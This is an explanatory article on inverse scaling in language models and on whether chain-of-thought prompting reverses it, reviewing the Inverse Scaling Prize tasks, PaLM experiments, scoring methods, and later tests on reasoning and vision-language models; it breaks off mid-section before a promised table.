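# Chain-of-thought prompting as a remedy for inverse scaling, and when step-by-step reasoning helps or hurts

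## Why larger models can do worse, and what step-by-step prompting is

Inverse scaling is a pattern in which larger language models score worse on a task than smaller ones. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. In 2022, researchers at Google tried CoT prompting as a remedy for inverse scaling and found that the downward trend reversed on several tasks, but not all. Researchers have since tried to establish when written reasoning improves an answer, makes no difference, or does harm.

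### Prediction and scale

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers train it on very large collections of text, typically from the internet. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to give a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. This reduces the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. To write text, the model outputs one token, adds it to the input and repeats.

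Loss falls in a regular way with scale, which here means the size of a model's training, measured in parameters or in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that training took). The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives a well-known formula, fitted to more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

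N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Increasing them cannot bring the loss below the constant 1.69. Multiplying N by ten cuts the second term by a little over half. Models with lower loss usually do better on other tasks too, such as answering questions or doing arithmetic, so developers have kept building larger models.

Predicting text well can make a network worse at some tasks, because it also predicts human mistakes, famous phrases and repetitive patterns where these are the wrong output. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) defines inverse scaling as task performance getting worse while loss on the training objective gets better. To detect it, researchers plot accuracy against scale and look for a decline.

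Accuracy can also change direction as models grow. In U-shaped scaling it falls and then rises, while in inverted-U scaling it rises and then falls. A downward trend across all the models available today may be the left half of a U, so it is not enough to predict how the next, larger model will perform.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Most later work in this field stems from a public contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran in 2022 to collect examples of inverse scaling. Entrants submitted at least 300 questions with answers, a plot of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on them, and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to guard against tasks that merely exploited a quirk of GPT-3. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000. They awarded no second or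 grand prizes, largely because no task demonstrated a serious real-world consequence convincingly enough.

Inverse scaling is easy to fake, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" in a quiz makes better models score worse. To check for labelling errors, the organisers had crowd workers answer a sample of at least 50 questions from each winning task, and the workers agreed with the official answers on 98 to 100 percent of them. The models' scores therefore fell on questions that people find straightforward.

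The organisers proposed four causes of inverse scaling, based on the winning entries. One is a strong prior, where the model relies more on text memorised in training than on the prompt. In the Memo Trap task, for example, the model must complete the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". Larger models are more likely than smaller ones to write "fonder".

Unwanted imitation means that the model reproduces errors common in human writing. The example is Modus Tollens, a task named after a rule of logic. Suppose that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that he has no dog. It follows that he has no pet, but people often get this type of inference wrong, and so did the larger models in the contest.

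In the third group of tasks, models are misled by a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the one they were set (the true task) but leads to a different answer. NeQA consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions with a "not" inserted. One asks whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon, and the larger models tended to answer "dog". McKenzie and colleagues describe how accuracy changes with model size. The smallest models can do neither task and score near chance. Somewhat larger models can do the distractor task, so they answer wrongly fairly consistently and score below chance. If still larger models learn the true task, accuracy rises again and the curve is U-shaped.

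The last cause involves demonstrations, which are solved examples placed in the prompt. A prompt with no demonstrations is called zero-shot, a prompt with one is called 1-shot, and a prompt with several is called few-shot. Correct demonstrations can still mislead a model. The Hindsight Neglect prompt opens with ten solved questions about bets, in which every good bet happened to win and every bad bet happened to lose. The final question describes a bet that won despite a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and only a 6 percent chance of gaining $5. Taking the bet was a mistake because the expected loss was $46.70, but a model that has learned to treat winning as the sign of a good decision will approve of it.

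The table lists all eleven tasks with the causes McKenzie and colleagues gave. The division into a true task and a distractor task follows *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), in which Wei, Kim and colleagues extended it to every task in the contest and called it speculative.

| Task | Proposed cause | True task | Distractor task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Strong prior | Repeat a sentence exactly, typing errors included | Write the more likely, corrected wording |
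| Memo Trap | Strong prior | Give a famous quotation a different ending | Recite the quotation |
| Redefine | Strong prior | Use a new definition (π is now 462; what is its first digit?) | Use the ordinary definition |
| Prompt Injection | Strong prior | Repeat or capitalise a sentence that contains a command | Carry out the command |
| Modus Tollens | Unwanted imitation | Judge whether a deduction is valid | Give the answer people commonly give |
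| Pattern Match Suppression | Distractor task | Break an alternating pattern at the end, as instructed | Continue the pattern |
| NeQA (also Negation QA) | Distractor task | Answer a question containing "not" | Answer it as if "not" were absent |
| Sig Figs | Distractor task | Round to a number of significant figures | Round to that number of decimal places |
| Into the Unknown | Distractor task | Choose the fact that would help explain an event | Choose the fact that repeats the prompt |
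| Hindsight Neglect | Spurious few-shot | Judge a bet by its expected value | Judge it by its outcome |
| Repetitive Algebra | Spurious few-shot | Solve a simple equation | Copy the answer of the last demonstration |

The four causes are hypotheses. The organisers inferred them from the tasks and the scaling curves, and did not run experiments that added or removed a cause. The categories also overlap, since a memorised quotation can also count as a distractor. They still have some use in predicting whether performance will recover at larger scale. McKenzie and colleagues thought recovery plausible for the distractor and few-shot tasks, but were less sure about the other two groups.

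Some of the datasets have weaknesses. The correct answer in Modus Tollens is always "yes", so the near-perfect score of the smallest models may only reflect a habit of answering "yes", and the drop to almost zero may only reflect a habit of answering "no". In Pattern Match Suppression, the sequence is supposed to end "unexpectedly", but the prompt doesn't define the word. Results also varied by model family. On Repetitive Algebra, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher got worse with scale, while Google's PaLM improved.

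We can't tell how common inverse scaling is from a contest that rewards examples of it. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) looked for it in five ordinary benchmarks, using 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The small models did better on average than the large ones on 115 of 1,485 problems, or 7.7 percent. This figure is probably too high, because Hakim selected the problems by this difference, and some will have qualified by chance.

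Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, applied a stricter threshold to 19 models that answer questions about images. They compared models within the same family on each category of question, and counted a case only when the smaller model was at least five questions ahead. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, about 3.6 percent, while the larger model was ahead in roughly three quarters. When they compared the smallest model in each family with the largest, only 9 of 666 comparisons met the threshold. Inverse scaling on everyday material thus looks like scattered local dips, and a steady decline over the whole range of sizes is rare.

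### Chain-of-thought prompting

Researchers had models write out their working before the practice was called chain-of-thought prompting. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) lists the "scratchpads" of Maxwell Nye and colleagues as a forerunner. In that work, models wrote out intermediate computations, mainly for problems about computer programs.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general prompting technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. An ordinary demonstration pairs a question with its answer. They added a few sentences of worked reasoning between the two, and for most of their arithmetic tests they placed eight such demonstrations before the new question. A large enough model then writes out its own reasoning before giving an answer.

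In their opening illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the model answered directly, without writing out any reasoning first, it gave 27. When the demonstration in the prompt included a rationale, the model wrote that 23 − 20 leaves 3, that 3 + 6 makes 9, and that the answer is 9. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so the model could read the 3 when it had to add 6.

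Two control experiments tested why this works. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning, which gave it extra tokens but no content. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both variants performed about as well as direct answering, so the gain on these arithmetic problems depended on writing meaningful steps before the answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting had limits from the start. It more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a benchmark of multi-step school mathematics problems, but on single-step problems it added very little or made results slightly worse. It also helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. This matters when reading scaling curves, because a prompt that lowers the scores of small models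 and raises those of large ones will tilt the curve upwards, whether or not it addresses the original cause of the decline.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the demonstrations were not essential. They placed the sentence "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer and let the model continue. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, another set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K. Eight demonstrations with rationales still did better on GSM8K, at 48.7 percent, but somebody has to write those for each kind of task, whereas the single sentence works unchanged across many. But on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, adding the sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8 to 64.6 percent.

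### Two ways of scoring an answer

These experiments do not all measure accuracy in the same way, and the difference can be large enough to change a conclusion. The Inverse Scaling Prize mostly used fixed options. The evaluator takes the probability P that the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(option) = P(option) / (sum of P over all the options)

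The option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. Suppose a model gives "fonder" a probability of 0.60 and "heavy" 0.02. After rescaling, these become about 0.97 and 0.03, and the evaluator marks the answer wrong. The remaining 0.38, spread over every other way of continuing the sentence, is ignored. Under this method a model always gives a valid answer, and a model with no ability at the task will score at about chance. Of the eleven tasks, only Prompt Injection has no set of options. Its metric is the loss on the correct continuation, so its results can worsen simply because a model assigns a higher probability to the wrong output.

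The alternative is to let the model generate text and then search that text for an answer. CoT prompting requires this because the model must write out its steps before it answers. In their experiment on the prize tasks, Wei and colleagues used the phrase "So the answer is" to locate the answer, and accepted only an exact match with the correct one. A model that reasons well but words its conclusion differently scores zero on that question, and a small model that cannot keep to the format may score far below chance. Their default results without CoT used the fixed options, so comparing the two conditions changes the scoring as well as the prompt.

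Results from Kojima and colleagues illustrate how much this can matter. To get the final answer, they used a second prompt containing the model's own reasoning followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and they tried more than one phrase. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, direct answering scored 12.7 percent with a phrase tailored to the answer format and 54.3 percent with the plain "The answer is". Step-by-step prompting scored 54.8 and 52.3 percent, respectively. Written reasoning therefore raised the score by 42 points with the tailored phrase and lowered it by 2 with the plain one. Guessing would score about 50 percent, which suggests that the 12.7 percent score reflects answers the evaluation could not parse more than wrong answers.

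### Models that reason without a prompt

Since these first papers, developers have built step-by-step reasoning into the models themselves. A reasoning model is trained to produce a long reasoning trace, the intermediate text before the answer, without being asked. Van Duijn and colleagues cite OpenAI's o-series as an example of giving a model more compute at the time of use. Developers can now scale the amount of reasoning as well as the size of the model. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) constructed tasks on which accuracy falls as the trace gets longer. Here, "inverse scaling" refers to model size unless the text says "with reasoning length".

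Researchers now set up their experiments differently. In 2022, direct answering was the baseline, and they tested the effect of adding reasoning. In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues had to state that they had disabled the models' "thinking modes" to measure the effect of size alone. They then repeated their 375 cases with a step-by-step instruction added to the prompt. The smaller model's median lead shrank from 8 questions to 0, although it was still at least five questions ahead in 96 cases. The lead shrank partly because the smaller model became less accurate in 251 of the 375 cases when it wrote out its steps.

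## The scaling experiment: eleven failing tasks with and without written reasoning

Most of the evidence that written reasoning can reverse inverse scaling comes from one experiment. Wei and colleagues ran all eleven Inverse Scaling Prize tasks on Google's PaLM at four sizes: 1 billion (1B), 8B, 62B and 540B parameters. The largest has about twice as many parameters as any model in the original contest and was trained with about five times as much compute.

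They compared five prompts:

- Default: the contest's own prompt, which has no demonstrations in seven of the eleven tasks.
- Official 1-shot: the default prompt preceded by one solved question, drawn at random from the dataset for each new question.
- Controlled 1-shot: one solved question that stays the same throughout the task.
- 1-shot CoT: the same fixed question with a hand-written rationale before its answer. The model then writes its own steps.
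- Zero-shot CoT: no added demonstration, only the sentence "Let's think step by step". The team ran this on the three larger models.

The controlled prompt separates the total gain into the effect of seeing a solved question (its difference from the default prompt) and the effect of adding reasoning (its difference from the CoT prompt). The team ran CoT on ten tasks and left out Prompt Injection, which is scored by loss rather than accuracy.

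### Scale on its own

With the default prompt, four tasks still showed inverse scaling: Pattern Match Suppression, Into the Unknown, Redefine and Prompt Injection. Repetitive Algebra improved with each increase in model size. The other six were U-shaped, with performance recovering at the largest one or two model sizes.

A U-shaped curve does not always mean full recovery. McKenzie and colleagues pointed out that on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. Accuracy on Modus Tollens also ended lower than it began, falling from 100 percent at 1B to 0 at 8B and then rising to 76.0 at 540B. Only Hindsight Neglect (46.7 to 88.3) and Sig Figs (40.8 to 59.9) ended higher than they began. The labels also depend on judgement. The loss on Prompt Injection improved from 2.2 to 1.7 between 62B and 540B, a late recovery like the one on NeQA,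 but the team classed the task as inverse scaling.

Each curve has four points, one for each model size. The smallest model, 1B, was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion, so training compute increased about 150-fold from 1B to 8B. A drop in performance between those two sizes could come from more parameters, more data or both.

Wei and colleagues also corrected the paper several times. In an early version, they mixed up the 62B results for Hindsight Neglect and NeQA, so they counted two U-shaped tasks among the first four winners instead of three. In a later version, they reported that Redefine still showed inverse scaling even with a demonstration, but this result came from an error in the released dataset and disappeared when they used the corrected data.

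### Separating the demonstration from the reasoning

One official demonstration made scaling on all four inverse tasks U-shaped or flat. But on six tasks the 540B model still did worse than the 1B model, or not much better, so Wei and colleagues then tried CoT. The table gives accuracy at 540B in percent and the two gains, calculated from their published scores, in percentage points.

| Task | Default | Controlled 1-shot | 1-shot CoT | Gain from demonstration | Gain from reasoning |
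|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Match Suppression | 0.1 | 0.2 | 52.2 | +0.1 | +52.0 |
| Into the Unknown | 36.7 | 47.5 | 83.4 | +10.8 | +35.9 |
| NeQA | 40.0 | 61.7 | 89.0 | +21.7 | +27.3 |
| Modus Tollens | 76.0 | 78.4 | 99.9 | +2.4 | +21.5 |
| Memo Trap | 40.2 | 65.9 | 82.5 | +25.7 | +16.6 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 88.3 | 86.7 | 97.1 | −1.6 | +10.4 |
| Redefine | 44.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 | +21.2 | +6.1 |
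| Resisting Correction | 82.7 | 98.3 | 98.4 | +15.6 | +0.1 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 90.6 | 79.3 | 64.5 | −11.3 | −14.8 |
| Sig Figs | 59.9 | 72.8 | 43.1 | +12.9 | −29.7 |
| Average | 55.9 | 65.6 | 78.2 | +9.8 | +12.5 |

CoT produced an average gain of 22 points over the default prompt, but nearly half of that came from the demonstration (the solved question), so comparing only these two prompts would overstate the effect of reasoning. On NeQA, accuracy rose by 49 points, of which the demonstration accounts for about 22. The demonstration accounted for most or all of the gain on Resisting Correction and Redefine, while reasoning made the larger difference on Into the Unknown, Modus Tollens and Pattern Match Suppression.

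The averages over the ten tasks show what happened to the scaling curves:

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 52.7 | 36.5 | 40.3 | 55.9 |
| Controlled 1-shot | 53.1 | 37.8 | 43.4 | 65.6 |
| 1-shot CoT | 34.4 | 66.1 | 68.2 | 78.2 |
| Zero-shot CoT | not run | 31.3 | 33.2 | 40.0 |

Adding a demonstration without a rationale kept the average curve U-shaped but raised scores at the largest model sizes. When the demonstration included a rationale, the average rose with each increase in model size. More than half of that rise came between 1B and 8B, and this step is so steep partly because CoT lowered the 1B average by 19 points. The clearest example is the Redefine task, whose curve counts as rising under CoT. The 540B model gained 6 points, but the 1B model fell from 69.3 to 47.8, and Wei and colleagues attribute the curve's new shape to the small models' losses.

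The 8B model's gains are more surprising, because models below about 100 billion parameters gained nothing on multi-step arithmetic in the first chain-of-thought experiments. Its score rose from 53.1 to 77.1 on Memo Trap and from 0 to 87.1 on Pattern Match Suppression. These tasks need only a sentence or two of reasoning, and a model can follow the pattern of the rationale closely. The 8B model stayed close to chance on NeQA and Into the Unknown, where it has to apply the pattern to new facts each time.

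The paper also contradicts itself on Pattern Match Suppression. The text of both the early and final versions lists it among the tasks that changed to positive scaling under CoT, but the results table labels its curve "Other". From the smallest model to the largest, the scores are 1.8, 87.1, 42.0 and 52.2. Reasoning removed a near-total failure, but the two largest models still did worse than the 8B model.

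### Where reasoning lowered the score

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting reduced accuracy most on Sig Figs. The 540B model chose the correctly rounded number 72.8 percent of the time after a plain demonstration and 43.1 percent after one with a rationale. The 62B model's score fell from 31.1 to 14.2 percent, while the 8B model's rose 3 points. Wei and colleagues first reported 32.5 percent for the 540B model with CoT, and they did not explain the change to 43.1 in the final version of their paper.

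With CoT, the 540B model's score on Repetitive Algebra fell from 79.3 to 64.5, while the 8B model's rose from 16.9 to 46.0 and the 62B model's from 36.8 to 51.2. The 540B model's losses on this task and Sig Figs appear only in the appendix, because the main discussion of CoT focuses on tasks that were still inverse at 540B or on which the 540B model did no better than the 1B model.

The scoring method may explain part of the algebra result. With the other prompts, the model only had to give a higher probability to 39 than to 35, for example. With CoT it had to write the number itself, so any arithmetic slip counted as an error. The 540B model scored 64.5 with a worked example and 68.2 with the zero-shot instruction. Such similar scores from very different prompts suggest that the model could write the right number roughly that often.

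The prompt's layout may also have contributed. The worked example comes first, followed by the task's own prompt, which contains ten equations answered with a bare number. The model may have imitated these answers, which show no reasoning and come right before its question. But Hindsight Neglect has the same layout and gained 10 points, so the layout cannot be the whole explanation.

The Sig Figs result is harder to explain because the answer is a single letter, which is easy to write. The model may have miscounted the digits in its reasoning, wrongly applied the decimal-place rule, or failed to end with an answer in the required form. The accuracy scores do not distinguish between these errors.

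Several of the 1B model's scores collapsed, with Resisting Correction falling from 96.1 to 0.8 percent and Memo Trap from 55.1 to 4.5. Wei and colleagues attribute the occasional drops at this size to small models' limited capacity for CoT reasoning, but the pattern of the drops suggests a narrower problem. The model stayed within 9 points of its controlled score on tasks answered with a letter or with yes or no, and its scores collapsed on tasks where it had to reproduce a particular word. Guessing between two options would score about 50 percent, so a score of 0.8 most likely means that the model did not produce the exact string that the scoring program looked for.

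Zero-shot CoT did worst. It clearly helped on only two tasks, Modus Tollens and Pattern Match Suppression, and it lowered the 540B model's score from 82.7 to 19.2 on Resisting Correction and from 40.2 to 0.3 on Memo Trap. Wei and colleagues often found no reasoning in the outputs, only blank lines after "Let's think step by step". The second prompt then asked for a final answer with no reasoning to base it on. These scores are therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning would have helped, but they show that the remedy depended on a person writing a suitable example for each task. In the earlier version, Wei and colleagues noted that most language model users do not provide one.

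### What the rationales contained

Three of the hand-written rationales appear in the paper, and each identifies the distractor and explains why it is wrong. The Redefine demonstration asks for the first digit of 998+109, with the expression treated as text. According to the rationale, no addition is needed and the answer is 9. In the Into the Unknown demonstration, the question is why Aaron cancelled a trip to Paris. The rationale explains that the option about Aaron liking croissants is wrong because the prompt already includes that fact, and that the correct option is the new fact, an internship offer.

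The example for Pattern Match Suppression is a row of six asterisks followed by five @ signs. According to the rationale, a sixth @ would be predictable, so the answer is an asterisk. This defines "unexpected", which the original task leaves undefined. When the same example included only the answer, the model scored 0.2 percent. It evidently could not infer the rule from the answer.

A rationale of this kind gives the model information about what the task requires and also prompts it to write out its own steps. A researcher could separate these effects by including the rationale in the demonstration but having the model answer the new question directly. The team did not run that condition, so the "gain from reasoning" in the table combines the effects of a better explanation and the model's own reasoning.

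The Redefine rationale may also have been too specific. The example covers only numbers read as text, but the dataset includes other kinds of redefinition, such as giving π the value 462. This would fit the small gain on that task, although nobody has tested this explanation with a different example.

### How far the design supports the result

Only the CoT answers could lose marks for their format, so the change in scoring makes CoT's gains more convincing and its losses less so. CoT still gained 27 points on NeQA and 36 on Into the Unknown. Its 30-point loss on Sig Figs may reflect worse answers, badly formatted answers or both.

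Each task had only one CoT demonstration, so the results don't show how much scores would vary with a different one. The two plain 1-shot prompts, which differ only in which solved question comes first, give some idea. The 540B model scored 50.5 on Modus Tollens with the official prompt and 78.4 with the controlled one. On Pattern Match Suppression, it scored 24.4 with the official prompt and 0.2 with the controlled one. These differences of 24 to 28 points are as large as many of the gains from reasoning, so the average over ten tasks is more trustworthy than the result for any single task.

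The Modus Tollens result deserves the least weight because every correct answer is "yes". The demonstration must therefore end in "yes" too, and a model that copied the form of the rationale would get full marks without checking the logic. Even the 1B model scored 99.6 percent under CoT. The 8B model scored 0 with the controlled prompt, which contained the same "yes", so copying the answer alone does not explain the result. The 540B model rose from 76.0 to 95.4 with the zero-shot instruction, which offers no solved example to copy. That is better evidence of a real gain, but only a test with invalid arguments could confirm that the model was distinguishing them from valid ones.

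The experiment covers one model family, and there are signs that others respond differently. McKenzie and colleagues tested prompts with up to 72 demonstrations, without rationales, on Gopher, Chinchilla and a model from Anthropic. Most trends improved, including those for Pattern Match Suppression, Prompt Injection, Repetitive Algebra and Modus Tollens. In other cases, such as Redefine on Gopher and Memo Trap on the Anthropic model, accuracy rose at every size but larger models still did worse than smaller ones. On Sig Figs, demonstrations lowered accuracy for all the models they tested, whereas a single demonstration had raised PaLM 540B's accuracy by 13 points.

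Adding more demonstrations did not always improve accuracy. On Resisting Correction, accuracy rose as the organisers added examples, then fell at the two largest numbers of examples. On NeQA, the larger Anthropic models did worse with examples, whereas PaLM 540B did better. If one demonstration fixes PaLM's performance on a task, that is therefore weak evidence that it will do the same for another model family.

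### The distractor-task explanation

Wei and colleagues explain U-shaped curves by the same three stages as the contest's organisers, in which small models can do neither task, larger ones do the distractor task, and the largest do the true task. The team did not test this hypothesis directly.

A simple calculation shows what the hypothesis implies for a task with two options. Let t be the share of questions on which the model does the true task, and d the share on which it does the distractor. It guesses on the rest and gets half of those right:

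accuracy = t + (1 − t − d) / 2 = 1/2 + (t − d) / 2

Accuracy is at chance when t and d are equal, and below chance when d is larger. PaLM 62B scored 29.0 percent on NeQA with the default prompt, so d exceeded t by 42 percentage points. PaLM 540B scored 89.0 percent with CoT, so t exceeded d by 78 points. A U-shaped curve appears if d grows first and t catches up later.

Accuracy measures only the difference between t and d, so the same improvement could come from learning the true task or from no longer falling for the distractor. On Hindsight Neglect, CoT raised the 8B model's accuracy from 14.0 to 56.5 percent. The model may have largely stopped judging bets by their outcome without clearly learning to judge them by their expected value.

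Wei and colleagues argue that measuring the distractor task by itself would be an imperfect test, because the two tasks can support each other as well as compete. For example, a model that lost the ability to answer what a beagle is would also lose the ability to answer what a beagle is not. Later work on negation took up this point and broke the task into its parts.

The explanation fits Hindsight Neglect well, but not Resisting Correction or Redefine. On Hindsight Neglect, PaLM with the default prompt began near chance, fell to 20.0 percent and then climbed to 88.3 percent. On Resisting Correction, the 1B model was already doing the true task, repeating sentences correctly 92.6 percent of the time. On Redefine, every model family in the contest started above chance. On these last two tasks, a larger model seems to lose an ability that a smaller one had. This is closer to the organisers'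 idea of a strong prior, in which memorised text overrides the prompt.

The success of the rationales indirectly supports the idea that distractors mislead the model. If they do, a sentence that points out the distractor and rejects it should help, and it did on most tasks. But a clear explanation would probably help on a difficult task whatever the cause of the failure.

### Missing ability or failure to draw it out

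Ethan Perez, one of the contest's organisers, objected to the first version of the PaLM paper because its prompts differed from the contest's. Some tasks that had no demonstrations in the contest had one in the paper, which Perez thought was probably a large hint. Wei and colleagues had also reduced the number of demonstrations in another task, although the demonstrations were the suspected cause of the inverse scaling. In the second version, they switched to the contest's exact prompts and thanked Perez. The separate tests with 1-shot and CoT prompts show how large such hints can be.

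The revised results led Perez and another commenter to discuss online what the failures meant. The commenter thought the failures on all four first-round tasks were simple gaps in capability, and that larger models would learn to do the tasks because most people can. The commenter offered an even bet that scale would solve NeQA within two years, and odds of about four to one if ordinary fine-tuning was allowed, both without CoT.

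Perez was less sure, because a model might have the necessary knowledge even if we can't reliably draw it out. Perez thought that existing models surely understood negation fairly well, so the failure on NeQA probably had some other cause. If CoT prompting could reverse the trend without any change to the model, then direct questioning might be the wrong way to find out what the model knew. The commenter accepted that such failures could exist but did not think these four tasks were examples.

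The PaLM scores on NeQA support Perez's view for the largest model, 540B. Its parameters were the same when it scored 40.0 percent and 89.0 percent, so it already had whatever it needed to answer, apart from what the worked example supplied. The 8B model fits the commenter's view better, since none of the five prompts raised its score above 56.0 percent. It was also not easy to elicit the ability from the 540B model, which scored only 35.3 percent with the zero-shot instruction.

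A larger model's low score on an inverse scaling curve may mean that it lacks the ability being tested, or that the prompt fails to bring that ability out. In the second case, the score underestimates the model, and the difference between its score and a smaller model's may come mainly from how each responds to the wording.

### The same tasks on later models

The first newer model tested was OpenAI's GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues received results on five of the tasks for the base model and an early version fine-tuned on human feedback. Both were close to perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and did well on Into the Unknown. Results on Pattern Match Suppression were mixed. Both scored below chance on Memo Trap, and the base model did worse there than every GPT-3 model.

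OpenAI reported results for a sixth task, Hindsight Neglect, on which accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100 percent with GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as the earlier models, since they had no details of how it was built. These results match their expectation that distractor and few-shot tasks would recover more readily than tasks with a strong prior. Sig Figs and NeQA were not among the six tasks, so GPT-4's results did not settle the bet.

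In 2025, the researchers who built new tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy also reran nine of the prize tasks. They tested three reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, with different amounts of reasoning. Most results stayed flat or improved as reasoning got longer. All three models improved on Resisting Correction and stayed above 98 percent on Modus Tollens throughout. Reasoning length made little difference on NeQA, Into the Unknown, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved on Redefine and Pattern Match Suppression.

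Memo Trap was the exception again. The two OpenAI models improved with more reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell when it began to reason at length, then held steady. The researchers concluded that different weaknesses cause inverse scaling with model size and problems with longer reasoning.

This rerun varied the amount of reasoning within each model but did not compare model sizes within a family, so it cannot show whether the original curves would still slope downwards. The datasets had also been public for some time, so the models may have seen the questions in training. The rerun left out Prompt Injection and Sig Figs, so it does not cover the task where CoT had done the most harm.

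### Models that answer questions about images

Saxena and colleagues found 375 cases of inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models came from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2), and each answered 29,386 questions. Thirteen types of question produced inverse scaling in at least three families, and the strongest cases involved comparing several images. On a jigsaw test, in which the model picks the missing piece of a picture, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 84.0 percent and a 30-billion-parameter one scored 60.0 percent.

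Those two models differ in more than size. The larger one is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it does less computation per token than the smaller model. When Saxena and colleagues repeated the analysis without such models, 193 of the 375 cases remained. Training data and image encoders can also differ within a family, so the results do not isolate the effect of parameter count.

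After a step-by-step instruction, the smaller model stayed ahead in 96 cases, the larger model took a clear lead in 101, and neither was far ahead in 178. On average, the larger models gained 5.2 percentage points and the smaller ones lost 3.9. PaLM's smallest and largest models show a similar split, so in both studies written reasoning reduced inverse scaling partly by making small models worse.

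With written reasoning, the larger models recovered 43.5 percent of the questions they had lost to the smaller ones. The benefit varied by type of question. Only 7.6 percent of these failures remained in the main test set of MMMU, a collection of university-level problems, compared with 42.1 percent in BLINK, which tests visual perception. Saxena and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps more when a model has recognised what is in the image and must draw a conclusion from it than when it has misread the image, but they did not test this. In one of their examples, the largest Qwen model examines four pictures, rejects the real photograph because its textures look too uniform, and chooses a fake.

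Part of the overall change may come from how the researchers selected the cases. They picked comparisons in which the smaller model was ahead, and some of those leads will have been luck that would shrink in any second run. When they repeated the direct test for six of the strongest cases, individual leads moved by up to 11 questions but the average stayed at 31.5, so chance explains little of the change in those cases. They did not repeat it for the weaker cases, where a lead of five or six questions could easily disappear even without written reasoning.

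In the direct condition, some models wrote out their steps even when told to reply with a single letter. On a set of questions about diagrams, the InternVL models did the opposite, almost always giving just a letter when told to think step by step. The experiment therefore compares two instructions, which the models did not always follow.

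## The decomposition experiment: questions with a negation in them

A model's accuracy on NeQA shows how much more often it does the true task than the distractor task, but not which of the two changes as models grow. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) separately measured how well models answer the questions with the negation left out and how well they notice the negation. The score on questions without negation rose steadily with scale, while the ability to notice a negation appeared suddenly. Together, these two trends can make accuracy on the full task fall, rise or follow a U-shaped curve as models grow.

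Language models were already known to handle negation poorly. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022), Jang, Ye and Seo tested models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on negated versions of nine tasks. Larger models performed worse, even when given solved examples or fine-tuned on negated prompts.

### The questions and the prompts

NeQA had 300 questions when it won its prize, and the version in the paper has 1,718. Zhang and colleagues took 500 from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and negated them in six ways, such as changing "is" to "isn't" or "able" to "unable". They built the other 1,218 from NegatedLAMA, which pairs simple factual questions with negated versions. Every question has two options, and negating the question changes which one is correct. For "Child does not want?", with the options "love" and "marriage", the official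 answer is "marriage".

They tested 17 models from four families: OpenAI's original GPT-3, the GPT-3 Text Series (versions that OpenAI trained further with human examples or feedback), Cohere's models, and AI21 Labs' Jurassic. The main comparison used three prompts:

- Zero-shot: the question and its two options.
- Zero-shot with a hint: the same, plus a sentence saying that if the question contains a negation, the model should choose the wrong answer to the original question.
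- Few-shot CoT: three solved questions, each with the same two-step rationale. It answers the question without the negation, then takes the other option.

The experiments used only 100 questions, which Zhang and colleagues drew at random from 944. Those 944 came from sources they selected because scores on the plain versions clearly improved with scale. Selecting sources this way makes the trends steeper. It also means the sample was chosen to show half of the explanation, that scores on the plain questions rise with scale. With 100 questions, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

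### How the curves changed

With the zero-shot prompt, accuracy fell with scale in three of the four model families. GPT-3, for example, scored 54, 54, 36 and 33 percent from the smallest model to the largest. In the fourth family, the Text Series, accuracy fell and then rose. With few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, Zhang and colleagues classed the scaling trend as positive in all four families, and GPT-3 scored 48, 48, 53 and 65 percent.

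The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest model in each family, and for three versions of the largest Text Series model. It includes a fourth prompt, with demonstrations but no rationales, from the paper's appendix.

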